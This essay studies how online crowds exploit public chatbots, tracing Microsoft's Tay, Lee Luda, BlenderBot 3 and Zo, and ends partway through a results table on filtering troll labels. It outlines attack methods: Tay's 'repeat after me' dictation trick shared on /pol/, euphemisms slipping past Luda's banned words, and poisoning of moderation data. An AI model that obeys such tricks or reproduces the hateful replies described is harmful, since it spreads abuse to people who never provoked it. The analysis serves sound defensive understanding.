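# How online communities jointly exploit public AI systems, and what this means for releasing them

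## What coordinated exploitation is and how it works

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, an experimental chatbot that wrote like a teenage girl and was built to pick up language from the people who talked to it. Within hours someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to Tay's account and urged other users to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). The thread drew 315 replies, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, and users posted screenshots there of what they had got Tay to write. Microsoft took the bot offline in less than a day.

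Coordinated exploitation is when several people use shared targets, instructions or results to make an AI system behave against its maker's intent. The term applies whatever the motive, so it covers pranks and protests as well as malicious attacks. The participants need not know one another or have the same reasons for taking part.

Coordinated exploitation resembles two older ideas. One is the raid, in which users of one site organise, loosely and at short notice, to disrupt another. *You Know What to Do* (Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues, 2018) points out that the victims of a raid are the people who use the other site. Coordinated exploitation instead targets a machine's behaviour, although people may also get hurt. The other idea is algorithmic collective action, the research term for users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic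 Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a possible complement to regulation, so the same technique can serve ends that many people would call legitimate.

### Four points of attack

A crowd can exploit a public AI system by influencing what the system learns from users, what it says or draws when prompted, what it reads on the web, or who can reach it.

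Learning from users means updating a deployed system on what its users write or how they rate its replies. For example, players of an online game type slurs at a bot that reuses their phrases, and the bot greets the next player with one. This damage outlasts the conversation that caused it and affects people who did nothing to provoke it.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour instead of one narrow task. For example, a forum member posts a prompt that worked, and hundreds of others paste it into their own sessions. Prompting usually doesn't change the system, so each of them has to carry out the attack again. This is why communities that trade jailbreaks also work to keep them usable after the maker patches the model.

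Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so people can influence their answers without ever talking to them. For example, members of a group post the same invented fact on several sites, and a chatbot repeats it to a stranger. This is data poisoning, which means trying to change what a system says by planting material it will learn from or look up. When the planted material contains instructions, security researchers also call it prompt injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a classification of attacks on language models, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking because the instructions reach the model through web pages, files or other outside sources rather than directly from the attacker.

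Coordinated exploitation starts with access, because a crowd can do little with a system that only a few people can reach. For example, someone in a chat group might share a login for a model that its maker has opened only to selected testers.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) publishes an official vocabulary of attacks on machine learning, arranged partly by what the attacker is able to do. Its list of capabilities, as *SoK* (2026) reproduces it, includes control of training data, the ability to send queries, and control of outside resources. These closely match learning, prompting and reading. But NIST's categories describe what an attacker can do, so they apply equally to a lone specialist and a large group of amateurs.

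One defence that makers use is a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks those it judges harmful. Another is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its faults. The prompts may be identical to those of a hostile forum. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report faults to the owner. In a staged release, the maker opens a system to successively larger or less vetted groups, with checks between the steps, which delays its exposure to hostile communities. In iterative deployment, the maker releases the system to the public early and corrects it based on what its use, including hostile use, reveals. The two approaches can overlap.

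### Four levels of coordination

*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) argues that a learning algorithm that withstands any single attacker may still fail against a group. However large the group is, its members have to coordinate. Karan (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, ran experiments in which members of a collective carried out the common plan imperfectly. Enough of this noise cut the success rate from 100% to just under 60% in some settings, and a collective twice as large with four times the noise did worse than the smaller one. This work concerns systems that learn from their users' data, and it transfers poorly to jailbreaks, which one person can find alone. A crowd helps there because more people are searching and a successful jailbreak is copied faster.

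What a maker should have expected and could have done therefore depends partly on how organised the crowd was. News reports call very different episodes "coordinated", so it helps to place them on a scale from least to most organised.

| Level | What people do | Evidence that would place an episode there |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit call | Someone names a target, asks others to act and supplies instructions | The post itself, dated before the surge, and participants reporting back to the same place |
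| Exchange of methods | People trade and improve methods over days or months | Threads or channels in which one user's method turns up, altered, in another user's posts |
| Imitation | People see a trend and copy it on their own | Activity that rises after screenshots or press coverage spread, with no sign of contact between accounts |
| One person | A single user or organisation acts alone | Logs or a first-hand account that trace the behaviour to one source |

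A surviving post that calls for a raid is the best evidence and often the hardest to get. 4chan's rules forbid such calls, and users who make them risk a ban, so a call may consist of a link and the words "you know what to do". In *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, Hine and colleagues (2016) developed a way to look for raids without such a post. They took 19,568 YouTube videos linked from threads on /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. For each thread, they rescaled time as (t − t_link) / (t_last − t_link), so that 0 marks the moment of the link and 1 the last post in the thread. They then shifted the series of forum posts along the series of YouTube comments until the two matched best. That shift is the lag, and a lag near zero means that people were posting in both places at the same time.

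For about 14% of the videos, comments peaked while people in the thread were discussing them. The researchers accept that ordinary curiosity alone could explain this. Their stronger evidence is that hateful comments became more frequent as the lag approached zero, and that the closely synchronised videos tended to share commenters with other videos, which suggests that the same accounts moved from target to target. *TUBERAIDER* (2023), a later study that traces attacks on YouTube videos to the forums behind them, also starts from a surge of comments while a thread is active.

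A link on a hostile forum is weak evidence that a video was raided. Mariconti and colleagues applied strict thresholds to 1,217 videos linked on /pol/ (a lag of under a day, and more than one hateful comment per 10,000 seconds), and only 428 counted as raided.

Outsiders can see less of the evidence when the target is an AI system. YouTube comments are public and show a time and an account name, while most chatbot conversations are visible only to the user and the company. The public sees screenshots, which people choose for effect and can fake. Placing a case on the scale with confidence usually requires either the forum's own archive or a disclosure from the company. If neither exists, the lower level is the safer guess.

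A single episode can also span several levels. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) arranged the /pol/ posts about Tay chronologically. A link came first, followed by hours of more or less random provocation and then a post with instructions. Meanwhile, other Twitter users noticed what they could make Tay say and joined in, as BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes.

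A high level of coordination does not guarantee an effect either. In September 2016, after Google had announced machine-learning tools against trolling, a thread on /pol/ launched "Operation Google" with an explicit call and instructions for users to poison such tools by writing company names in place of racial slurs. Use of "google" on the board immediately rose to more than five times its usual rate, but the burst was over four days later. The campaign had almost no visible effect outside the board. In a 1% sample of public tweets, Hine and colleagues found its most popular hashtag in 5 of about 3 million tweets on the busiest day, and they remarked that press coverage had suggested something much bigger.

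### Before Tay

Online groups had manipulated simpler systems for years before they exploited public AI systems. In 1999, a few friends wrote scripts and enlisted readers to push themselves past Bill Gates in an online Time magazine poll, according to *Time's hacked poll*, a Kottke blog post by one of the friends. In 2009, 4chan users manipulated another Time poll on a far larger scale.

Time's 2009 poll asked readers to rate candidates for the world's most influential person, including 4chan's founder, Christopher Poole, known as "moot". Regulars of the site's "random" board, /b/, noticed that the poll accepted votes from any program that sent them in the right form. Music Machinery's *Inside the precision hack* (2009), whose author interviewed one of the organisers, reports that several people wrote programs that voted automatically. Others scattered links around the web that cast a vote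 for moot when clicked, so fans of rival candidates unknowingly voted against their own favourites. Time deleted millions of votes and began to check where votes came from. The group then opened a chat channel and recruited more people, and one member soon found a way round the check. One voting program delivered about 10 million votes in two weeks, about 3% of the total.

The group then tried something harder, arranging the top 21 names so that their first letters spelled "marblecake, also the game", a private joke. One organiser did this with two short scripts. Music Machinery estimated that about a dozen people did the core of the work and about a thousand more downloaded and ran the tools.

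About two weeks before the result, Time added reCAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to type two distorted words. Automatic voting stopped immediately and the message was scrambled. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes how the group then tried what would now be called data poisoning. reCAPTCHA had the answer to only one of the two words and used visitors' answers to identify the other, so the group repeatedly typed the same obscenity for the unknown word, hoping the system would accept it everywhere. The project's leader, Luis von Ahn, explained that this failed because the service handled over 400 million tests a week and showed each unknown word to several random users, so 200,000 false answers were far too few. He said the group would have needed at least 100 times as many, and that other protections would have stopped even that.

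The only method left was typing by hand. The group calculated that it needed 191,209 votes, divided them among six candidates, and found quirks in Time's ranking rules that saved about 46,000 of them. Some members worked for more than 40 hours. The message was back in place when Time (2009) announced on 27 April that moot had won with 16,794,368 votes and an average rating of 90 out of 100, against 47 for the runner-up.

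The evidence of coordination is unusually good. Much of the story rests on what participants told a sympathetic blogger, but anyone could read the message in the published result, and von Ahn confirmed that there were roughly tens of millions of votes before the test was added and about 200,000 after. Time acknowledged only that its staff had stopped "several attempts to hack the vote", and its managing editor said that doubting an internet poll was "kind of the point". Music Machinery blamed the outcome on incompetence. The Kottke post is kinder, and I think it is closer to the truth, at least in saying that no open poll can be made safe against a large and determined group.

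 The reCAPTCHA test did not stop the group, but it made each vote cost human time.

Anthony Garvan's game *Bot or Not?* (2014) had no comparable protection. It paired each player with a random partner and asked them to guess whether the partner was a person or a bot. The bot learned from its earlier conversations. After the game spread on Reddit, Garvan tried it himself, typed a greeting, and got a racial slur in reply. From comments on the game, he learned that some users had realized the bot would eventually reuse what people said to it, and that "a handful of people" had then spammed it with racist messages. He removed the slurs and made the game tease anyone who tried to put them back, which solved at least part of the problem. Garvan told the story in March 2016, the week Tay was released, and NDTV carried a Washington Post article that quotes him.

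Garvan's account mentions no call to act. Users discussed the weakness in public and a few exploited it, so the episode falls somewhere between an exchange of methods and imitation. This rests on the word of one developer who had access to the comments. A few users were enough because the bot took phrases directly from its players, without comparing answers from several strangers as reCAPTCHA does.

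A single organization can sometimes produce what could pass for the work of a crowd. In 2015 Coca-Cola ran a campaign that automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures made of text. A staff member at the news site Gawker noticed that the company's account would republish a white-nationalist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that fed the campaign passages from *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account republished several before the company ended the campaign.

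## Microsoft's Tay, 2016

Microsoft's research and Bing divisions made Tay partly to entertain people and partly to study how they talk online. The bot imitated the way Americans aged 18 to 24 wrote on social media, and was available on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016), published on launch day, lists what Microsoft said it used to build Tay: anonymised public data, AI techniques, and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Users could ask Tay for jokes or horoscopes, play games with it, or send it a selfie for comment. Microsoft also recorded each user's conversations to tailor the bot's replies to that person.

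"The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," the Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News before Tay's release. Microsoft did not explain what this meant technically, and people have argued about that ever since.

### XiaoIce and the preparations

Before Tay, Microsoft had released a similar and successful chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people often turned to XiaoIce after losing a job or a partner. Vanian put its audience at 15 million people, while Microsoft put it at 40 million.

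*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) explains how XiaoIce worked, drawing on an account by the head of its development team. The developers assumed that most conversations follow common scenarios that people have already played out online. XiaoIce stored such exchanges, searched them for ones that resembled the current conversation, and ranked the possible replies. The team said its stored scenarios covered 51% of common human conversations. Neff and Nagy write that Microsoft based Tay on this technology, but the company never published how much of the design the two bots shared.

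Microsoft had prepared for abuse. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. It also had stock answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, and Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video gaming. But the filters had obvious gaps. Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) pointed out that developers usually stop chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such block.

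### From launch to shutdown

Tay posted its first tweet on the morning of 23 March. The best timeline of what followed is in Exploring Possibility Space, by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University. Thomas dated the first /pol/ thread about Tay to 11:00 but gave no time zone. Know Your Meme dates a /pol/ post that shared the bot to about 2 pm Eastern time, which is 11:00 Pacific. If both sources mean the same thread, Thomas was using Pacific time, and the rest of his timeline can be converted too.

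| Eastern time (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00, 23 March | Launch, counting back 16 hours from the shutdown |
| 14:00 | First /pol/ thread about Tay |
| 19:50 | A Twitter user stumbles on the "repeat after me" function |
| 19:55 | Someone posts instructions for it on /pol/, with an example |
| Just after midnight | Tay signs off |

By this estimate, Tay was online for about twelve hours before /pol/ users had a reliable method, and for only about four hours afterwards. Until the instructions appeared, they had only the call to flood the bot with abuse.

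Users of 8chan, a similar message board, also took part. Neff and Nagy cite a news report that people on both boards shared screenshots of private conversations with Tay and explained how to make it repeat racist statements. Neither Neff and Nagy nor BuzzFeed News says when the 8chan threads were posted or quotes a call to act from them, so the evidence of coordination is weaker for 8chan than for /pol/.

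In about 16 hours Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of 100 a minute, which was too many for a research team to read as they appeared. At ten seconds per tweet, about 17 people would have had to read without a break to keep up with the average. Microsoft had not planned for this kind of review. An article in the AI Incident Database contrasts Tay with M, a Facebook assistant that combined AI with human staff, and notes that no human made the final decision on what Tay posted. Nobody has published a count of the offensive tweets, but if even one in a hundred had been offensive, Tay would have posted an average of one a minute.

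### The "repeat after me" function

To use the function, a user told Tay to repeat what came next and supplied a text, which Tay then posted. BuzzFeed News describes an exchange in which a user tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay, and Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues. The user then asked it to repeat the remark, and it did. Tay's stock refusals evidently didn't cover text it was repeating.

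Users also sent pictures of Hitler to exploit Tay's picture feature, which circled a face and put a caption over it. The feature had few captions, so users could easily find an unfortunate match.

In *Repeat After Me* (2016), Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the blog flyingpenguin, said that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that Tay's offensive tweets were "almost always dictation". He called the repeat function a backdoor and compared it to a shop's card terminal that still accepts test cards after going into service. In his account, users published a screenshot of only the last step, which made it look as if Tay had come up with the words.

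Thomas largely agreed. He thought developers had written the function as a rule for their own use and forgotten to remove it. He therefore blamed poor quality assurance. Microsoft would not have needed special insight into trolls to catch such a defect before release.

*Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016) independently supports part of this. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated. But "many" is weaker than "almost always", and The Verge also found offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. Ottenheimer published only a small sample, which he described as non-random. Microsoft began deleting the tweets within a day, so his count is very hard to check.

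In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas tried to trace the function to ALICE, a free chatbot whose replies come from hand-written rules. He found the commands "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a 2001 copy of ALICE's rules and inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or something like it. His own test supports this only weakly, because ALICE did not obey "repeat after me", the only one of the two commands that Tay is known to have obeyed. When he typed both into a working version of ALICE, "repeat this" produced an echo, but "repeat after me" produced three dots. In the 2001 copy, the reply to "repeat after me" was a refusal to play word games. Ottenheimer nevertheless called the result "scientific proof", although Thomas had warned that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong.

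Tay's "repeat after me" function may have been a deliberate feature rather than a leftover. Microsoft promoted Tay partly as a bot to play games with, and BuzzFeed News called the function a game.

### Did Tay learn abuse from its users?

In the more familiar account, the public taught Tay to be racist. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) said that the bot analysed the tweets people sent it and incorporated their language. IEEE Spectrum repeated this in 2019. If this account is right, users dictating Tay's words was a smaller problem than Tay learning from them, because a bot that has learned abuse can also direct it at people who did nothing to provoke it.

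Some of Tay's offensive replies went to people who had not asked for them. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes a reporter teasing Tay about its taste in pop music and getting back a remark about rape. The Verge found that Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and had also said it loved feminism.

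None of these examples shows that Tay learned anything during its 16 hours. Showing this would require a distinctive phrase that users fed to the bot and that it later produced, unprompted, for someone else. Thomas first wrote that this had happened, but he withdrew the claim after searching for a case and finding none. He thought the Gervais answer was an ordinary error by a program that builds sentences from a large body of text, and that Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and attached them to the wrong person.

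Teaching material still repeats the story. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) describes a user's tweet that blamed Jews for the 9/11 attacks, and a tweet from Tay soon afterwards that made the same claim. This is closer to the evidence needed, but without the full thread, nobody can tell whether Tay had learned the claim or another user had dictated it.

Such questions are easy to settle with the right records. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after its launch. The developer found in the logs that a single abusive user was responsible. Microsoft recorded Tay's conversations but has not published them. Even a complete set of timestamped tweets would help. For example, if the "repeat after me" function became known at about 19:50, any offensive tweet from before then probably had another cause.

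A third explanation, which Merity gives in the blog post *TayAndYou*, is that Tay was offensive from the start because Microsoft's training data already contained the abuse. Merity found that one of Tay's apparently witty replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and wrote that most of the replies that drew attention were likely near-copies of older posts. On this view, Tay may not have learned from its users at all.

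This fits what Neff and Nagy report about XiaoIce, since a bot that searches stored conversations for a reply will reproduce old tweets. It would also explain why people who had not provoked Tay sometimes got abuse. But Merity showed very few matches, and the same design could learn from users if it added their messages to its store while running.

Microsoft's statements don't make clear whether Tay changed while it was online or whether engineers planned to retrain it later. The company said on 24 March that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and Lee wrote that he had expected the AI to improve through increased interaction.

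There is good evidence that the function existed, that someone posted instructions for it on /pol/, and that it produced many of the worst tweets. It may well have produced most of them, but the evidence for that is largely Ottenheimer's count. Some offensive tweets certainly had another source, but it is unproven whether that was old data, live learning or both. The connection to ALICE is also unproven.

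If dictation did most of the damage, Tay was mainly an attack by prompting, in which every participant had to repeat the trick, and Microsoft could have prevented most of it by removing one function. People usually cite Tay instead as the classic example of an attack on a system that learns from users. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, and many others drew much broader conclusions from Tay.

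### Microsoft's explanation and the replies

In an email to BuzzFeed News, Microsoft first blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In his post on 25 March, Lee wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets and took full responsibility for not foreseeing what had happened. He still described the cause as a coordinated attack in which "a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and said that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

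Lee never named the vulnerability. His word "specific" fits a single faulty function better than a general tendency to learn bad language, but this is only an inference. He also defended testing in public, two days after it had conspicuously failed. To do AI right, he wrote, "one needs to iterate with many people and often in public forums", which is an early argument for iterative deployment.

He promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, the company accidentally put it back online during a test. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck in a loop, tweeting at itself several times a second that it was too fast and should take a rest. More than 200,000 followers could see this in their feeds before Microsoft took the bot down again. Vanian's launch-day article had already shown Tay joking about cannabis, so those tweets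 were not a sign of new corruption.

Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, rejected the claim of coordination. He accepted that some users might have worked together, but thought outsiders often mistake a subculture's spontaneous behaviour for an organised plot, and that people don't need a plan to type outrageous things at a chatbot.

The posts on /pol/ show that he was partly wrong. Someone shared the target and someone later supplied a method, so part of the episode belongs at the most organised of the four levels of coordination. He was probably right about many of the other participants, who saw screenshots and joined in. Nobody knows how large each group was, and the length of the /pol/ thread doesn't help much because one person can post many replies or none. Microsoft had the account names and times that could have supported its claim, but released none of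 them.

Other critics thought the coordination was irrelevant. Sinders (2016), a researcher who worked with chatbots, argued in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that if people can teach a bot to be racist, its makers have designed it badly. She considered it a large oversight to release Tay on Twitter, given the site's history of harassment. After Tay called her a "stupid whore", the game developer Zoë Quinn, a main target of Gamergate, replied that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

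### Should Microsoft have expected it?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky give the most developed version of this criticism. They define learning software as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. When ordinary software misbehaves, someone can usually trace the error to the code, because the program is fixed at release. Learning software keeps changing after release, so its developers can't be confident of how it will behave. Miller and colleagues conclude that such software always has the kind of vulnerability Lee described. In their view, its developers should therefore expect trouble even if they can't predict what form it will take, and not knowing what a program will do doesn't excuse them for releasing it.

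They make four demands of developers whose software learns from the public:

- Control the environment in which the software first learns, so that it takes in good examples and isolates bad ones.
- Accept stronger law and regulation, with something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects.
- Be open about what nobody yet knows about the system.
- Test for longer, and add more filters and safety features, before anyone outside the development team feels the effects.

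The authors think a university review board would probably have objected to Tay. They also compare Tay with Candid, a social media app that used machine learning to score people's posts and hold back the negative ones. Candid's software could learn about language from the public without speaking to them.

Their argument assumes that Tay's learning caused the problem, which nobody has established. If the cause was the "repeat after me" function, the theory about learning software explains little of what happened. Their conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption, however, because a public bot that posts whatever a stranger dictates is an obvious risk, and an ordinary tester could have found it in minutes.

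Miller and colleagues call human monitoring during the first 24 hours a minimum professional standard, and claim that it would have kept all of the offensive tweets from the public. This would be true only if people had approved every tweet before it went out, which would have needed a large staff at 100 tweets a minute. Microsoft could have made this feasible by limiting how often Tay posted or how many people could talk to it, and Miller and colleagues do recommend a limited release after controlled testing. Their point about the audience is also a good one. If nothing offensive had appeared, the attackers would have had no public audience and would not have known whether they had succeeded.

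Neff and Nagy focus on how users and the bot produced its behaviour together, more than on who was at fault. They looked for recurring themes in 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April. Some users treated Tay as a victim, a naive creature that had reflected human ugliness. Others treated it as a threat and compared it to the machines in the Terminator films. Neff and Nagy found both views unsatisfying, because the first puts all the blame on people and the second puts it all on runaway technology.

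"Talking to Bots: Symbiotic Agency and the Case of Tay" proposes the term "symbiotic agency". The term builds on the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which people get something done by acting through others, as users did through Tay. A racist slogan that would have attracted little notice from an anonymous account made international news when it came from Microsoft's chatbot. What users tried to do also depended on what they imagined the bot to be. Many took it for an objective reflection of society, which made its offensive replies seem more meaningful and more worth provoking.

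Neff and Nagy give a useful account of why people enjoyed exploiting Tay, but it isn't evidence of what went wrong inside the bot. They say they did not set out to explain how or why Tay became antisocial. They also chose tweets that commented on the bot's personality and abilities, so their sample can't show how common each view was.

Their comparison with XiaoIce has a similar limit. They argue that the social setting must matter because much the same code worked well in China but turned into "a racist sociopath" in the United States. That is plausible, and they note that the Chinese networks were less public, which would have given pranksters a smaller audience. But the two bots also differed in language, training data and users, and Microsoft published neither design. Because of these differences, Microsoft could infer little from XiaoIce's millions of satisfied users about how a bot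 would fare on Twitter.

### Zo

In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor called Zo, which stayed active on social networks until 2019. It did not rely on judging whether a remark about a sensitive subject was offensive. IEEE Spectrum describes how Zo shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious topics, and left altogether if the user persisted, with a line such as "im better than u bye". (Later developers tried other ways of learning from hostile users, without avoiding whole subjects.)

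A rule of this kind has the opposite fault of blocking harmless conversations along with hostile ones, because it is triggered by the subject regardless of what the user means. Someone who wanted to talk about a family baptism, for example, could get the same refusal as someone trying to provoke an insult to a religion.

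## Chatbots released after Tay: Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Grok

Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Grok all gave offensive replies that made the news, although by their makers' accounts none of them retrained itself on users' messages while it was running. If so, all three followed the usual lesson from Tay, that a public chatbot should not learn directly from strangers.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The bot played a 20-year-old female student, and more than 750,000 people talked to it in under three weeks.

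According to Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, the trouble began on 30 December, when someone on Arca.live, a Korean forum with mostly male users, posted about sexualising Luda. Guides to making the bot talk sexually soon appeared on several boards, with screenshots as proof. Scatter Lab had given Luda a list of banned words, but users avoided them by using euphemisms. Choi's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* quotes forum users asking how far the bot would go and begging others to share their methods.

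There is fairly good evidence that the users were exchanging methods, because reporters quoted the posts while the threads were still active. However, nobody has published a count of the participants or shown one user improving on another's method, and none of the reports quotes a call for a mass raid. Some people were probably just copying what they saw. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) observes that people try all sorts of things on human-like chatbots and then show off the replies online.

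The evidence that users coordinated to elicit Luda's hateful replies is weak. Daum's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* gives several examples that users got without any special method. When a user asked about lesbians, Luda replied "I really hate it". Another asked whether it meant that women's rights were unimportant, and it said that it personally thought so. Asked what it would do if it had a disability, it said it would rather die. It also gave a real person's address to a user who asked where it lived.

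Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, responded on 8 January. He wrote that he had expected abuse and that no keyword filter could stop all of it. He planned to use the hostile messages as training material within three months, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). He denied that Luda was another Tay. He admitted that he did not know exactly how Microsoft had trained Tay, but supposed that it had learned directly from users. Human labellers would mark what was acceptable in Luda's conversations before Luda learned from them.

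Scatter Lab had prepared for users teaching Luda to be hateful, as in the familiar version of the Tay story. It was much less prepared for abuse already in the data, which was Merity's proposed explanation for Tay. That explanation is unproven for Tay but well supported for Luda, because South Korea's privacy regulator investigated how the bot worked. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings. Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. It then built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which Luda picked its replies.

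If the regulator was right, each of Luda's hateful replies was something a person had once typed to a friend or partner, though perhaps about something else. The same design would explain the stranger's address. Oh also concludes that Luda did not learn from its users after release, and argues that a few days was too short for them to have corrupted it. But Oh adds that outsiders can't check what the original conversations contained.

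Lee Jae-woong, who founded the Korean web portal Daum, put most of the blame on Scatter Lab and said it should have filtered out discrimination before launch. The company had a fixed list of possible replies and could have checked all of them in advance, but many were harmless on their own. "I really hate it", for example, is a fine answer to a question about olives. To catch the reply about lesbians, Scatter Lab would have had to check each message against the questions it might answer, which is a far bigger job than searching for offensive words.

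### Luda's withdrawal and return

Scatter Lab suspended Luda on 11 January 2021. By then users had discovered where the messages came from, and Oh writes that the company acted only after the privacy allegations. In April the regulator ordered it to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. People had uploaded their chats to two earlier Scatter Lab apps, one of which estimated how much a partner liked them. The regulator did not accept the mention of "new service development" in the apps' terms as consent to build a chatbot. The company had also posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with 22 names and 34 locations still in them.

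The penalty was for Scatter Lab's use of people's data, not for the hateful replies or the forum guides. It came to about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages the company had used. In June 2025, a civil court awarded plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, and Scatter Lab appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

Luda returned on 27 October 2022. The new version composed its own sentences, so it no longer sent people's stored messages word for word. Scatter Lab also added a system that detected abusive users and penalised them. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe, against a target of 99%. At that rate, about one reply in 227 is unsafe, and someone who received 300 replies in a day would see more than one on average.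 A random sample mostly measures ordinary conversations, so it can't show how often the bot would give unsafe replies to members of a forum who were looking for its faults.

### How BlenderBot 3 collected feedback

Meta took a different approach with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Meta wanted to learn from the public, including the hostile part of it. In *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), its developers name Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do. They describe a process with several steps between a user's message and any change in the bot:

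1. A visitor accepted terms that let Meta publish selected conversations with identifying details removed. Visitors could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research.
2. A safeguard classifier and a keyword list checked each message the visitor sent, and then the bot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject.
3. The visitor could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
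4. After a thumbs down, a menu asked whether the reply was off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or bad in some other way.
5. The bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.
6. Meta collected the conversations and ratings, and trained later versions on them in large batches.

Because of the last step, nothing a user typed could change the model for the next visitor. The bot kept notes on each conversation and searched the web, but it used the notes and search results only when writing a reply.

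Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, reporters nevertheless got it to say that Donald Trump was still president, repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and criticise Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They did this by prompting it, and there is no sign that they worked together, although published screenshots surely encouraged others to try. Shuster and colleagues had themselves published examples of conversations that got past the safety filter.

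In an early sample of 9,197 replies from the largest version of the bot, users flagged only 0.16%, about 15, as rude or inappropriate. This low rate is consistent with the bad press, because a reporter needs only one terrible reply and someone who has worked to get one has little reason to flag it. Users were much ruder than the bot. Paid reviewers judged 31% of human messages to be bad and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all human messages. Shuster and colleagues also found that users who sent one unsafe message were more likely to send others.

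### Finding the hostile users

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, builds on that last finding and studies how a bot could learn from the public without learning from its trolls. The researchers built a test called SafetyMix. They took messages that paid workers had written and correctly labelled as safe or unsafe, divided them among imaginary users, and made half of the users trolls. An ordinary troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on this mixture still had to tell safe messages from unsafe ones.

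All the filtering methods treat an example as suspicious if its label contradicts a model's prediction. To get these predictions, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. The simplest method removes each suspicious example. Another removes every example from a user who disagrees with the model too often. A third removes the users who disagree most often, then the suspicious examples from everyone else.

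The subtlest method, Soft PURR, gives each label a trust score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets how much each counts. Suppose a user marks a message as safe and the model assigns that label a probability of only 0.1. With α at 0.5, the label scores 0.5 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.15 if they average 0.2. A developer could then keep the label in the first case, as a possible honest disagreement, and discard it in the second.

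The table gives the classifier's error rate after training. Guessing would give 50%. A "gaslight" troll sends only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and labels them all safe.

| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the data | 4% | 31% | 21% |
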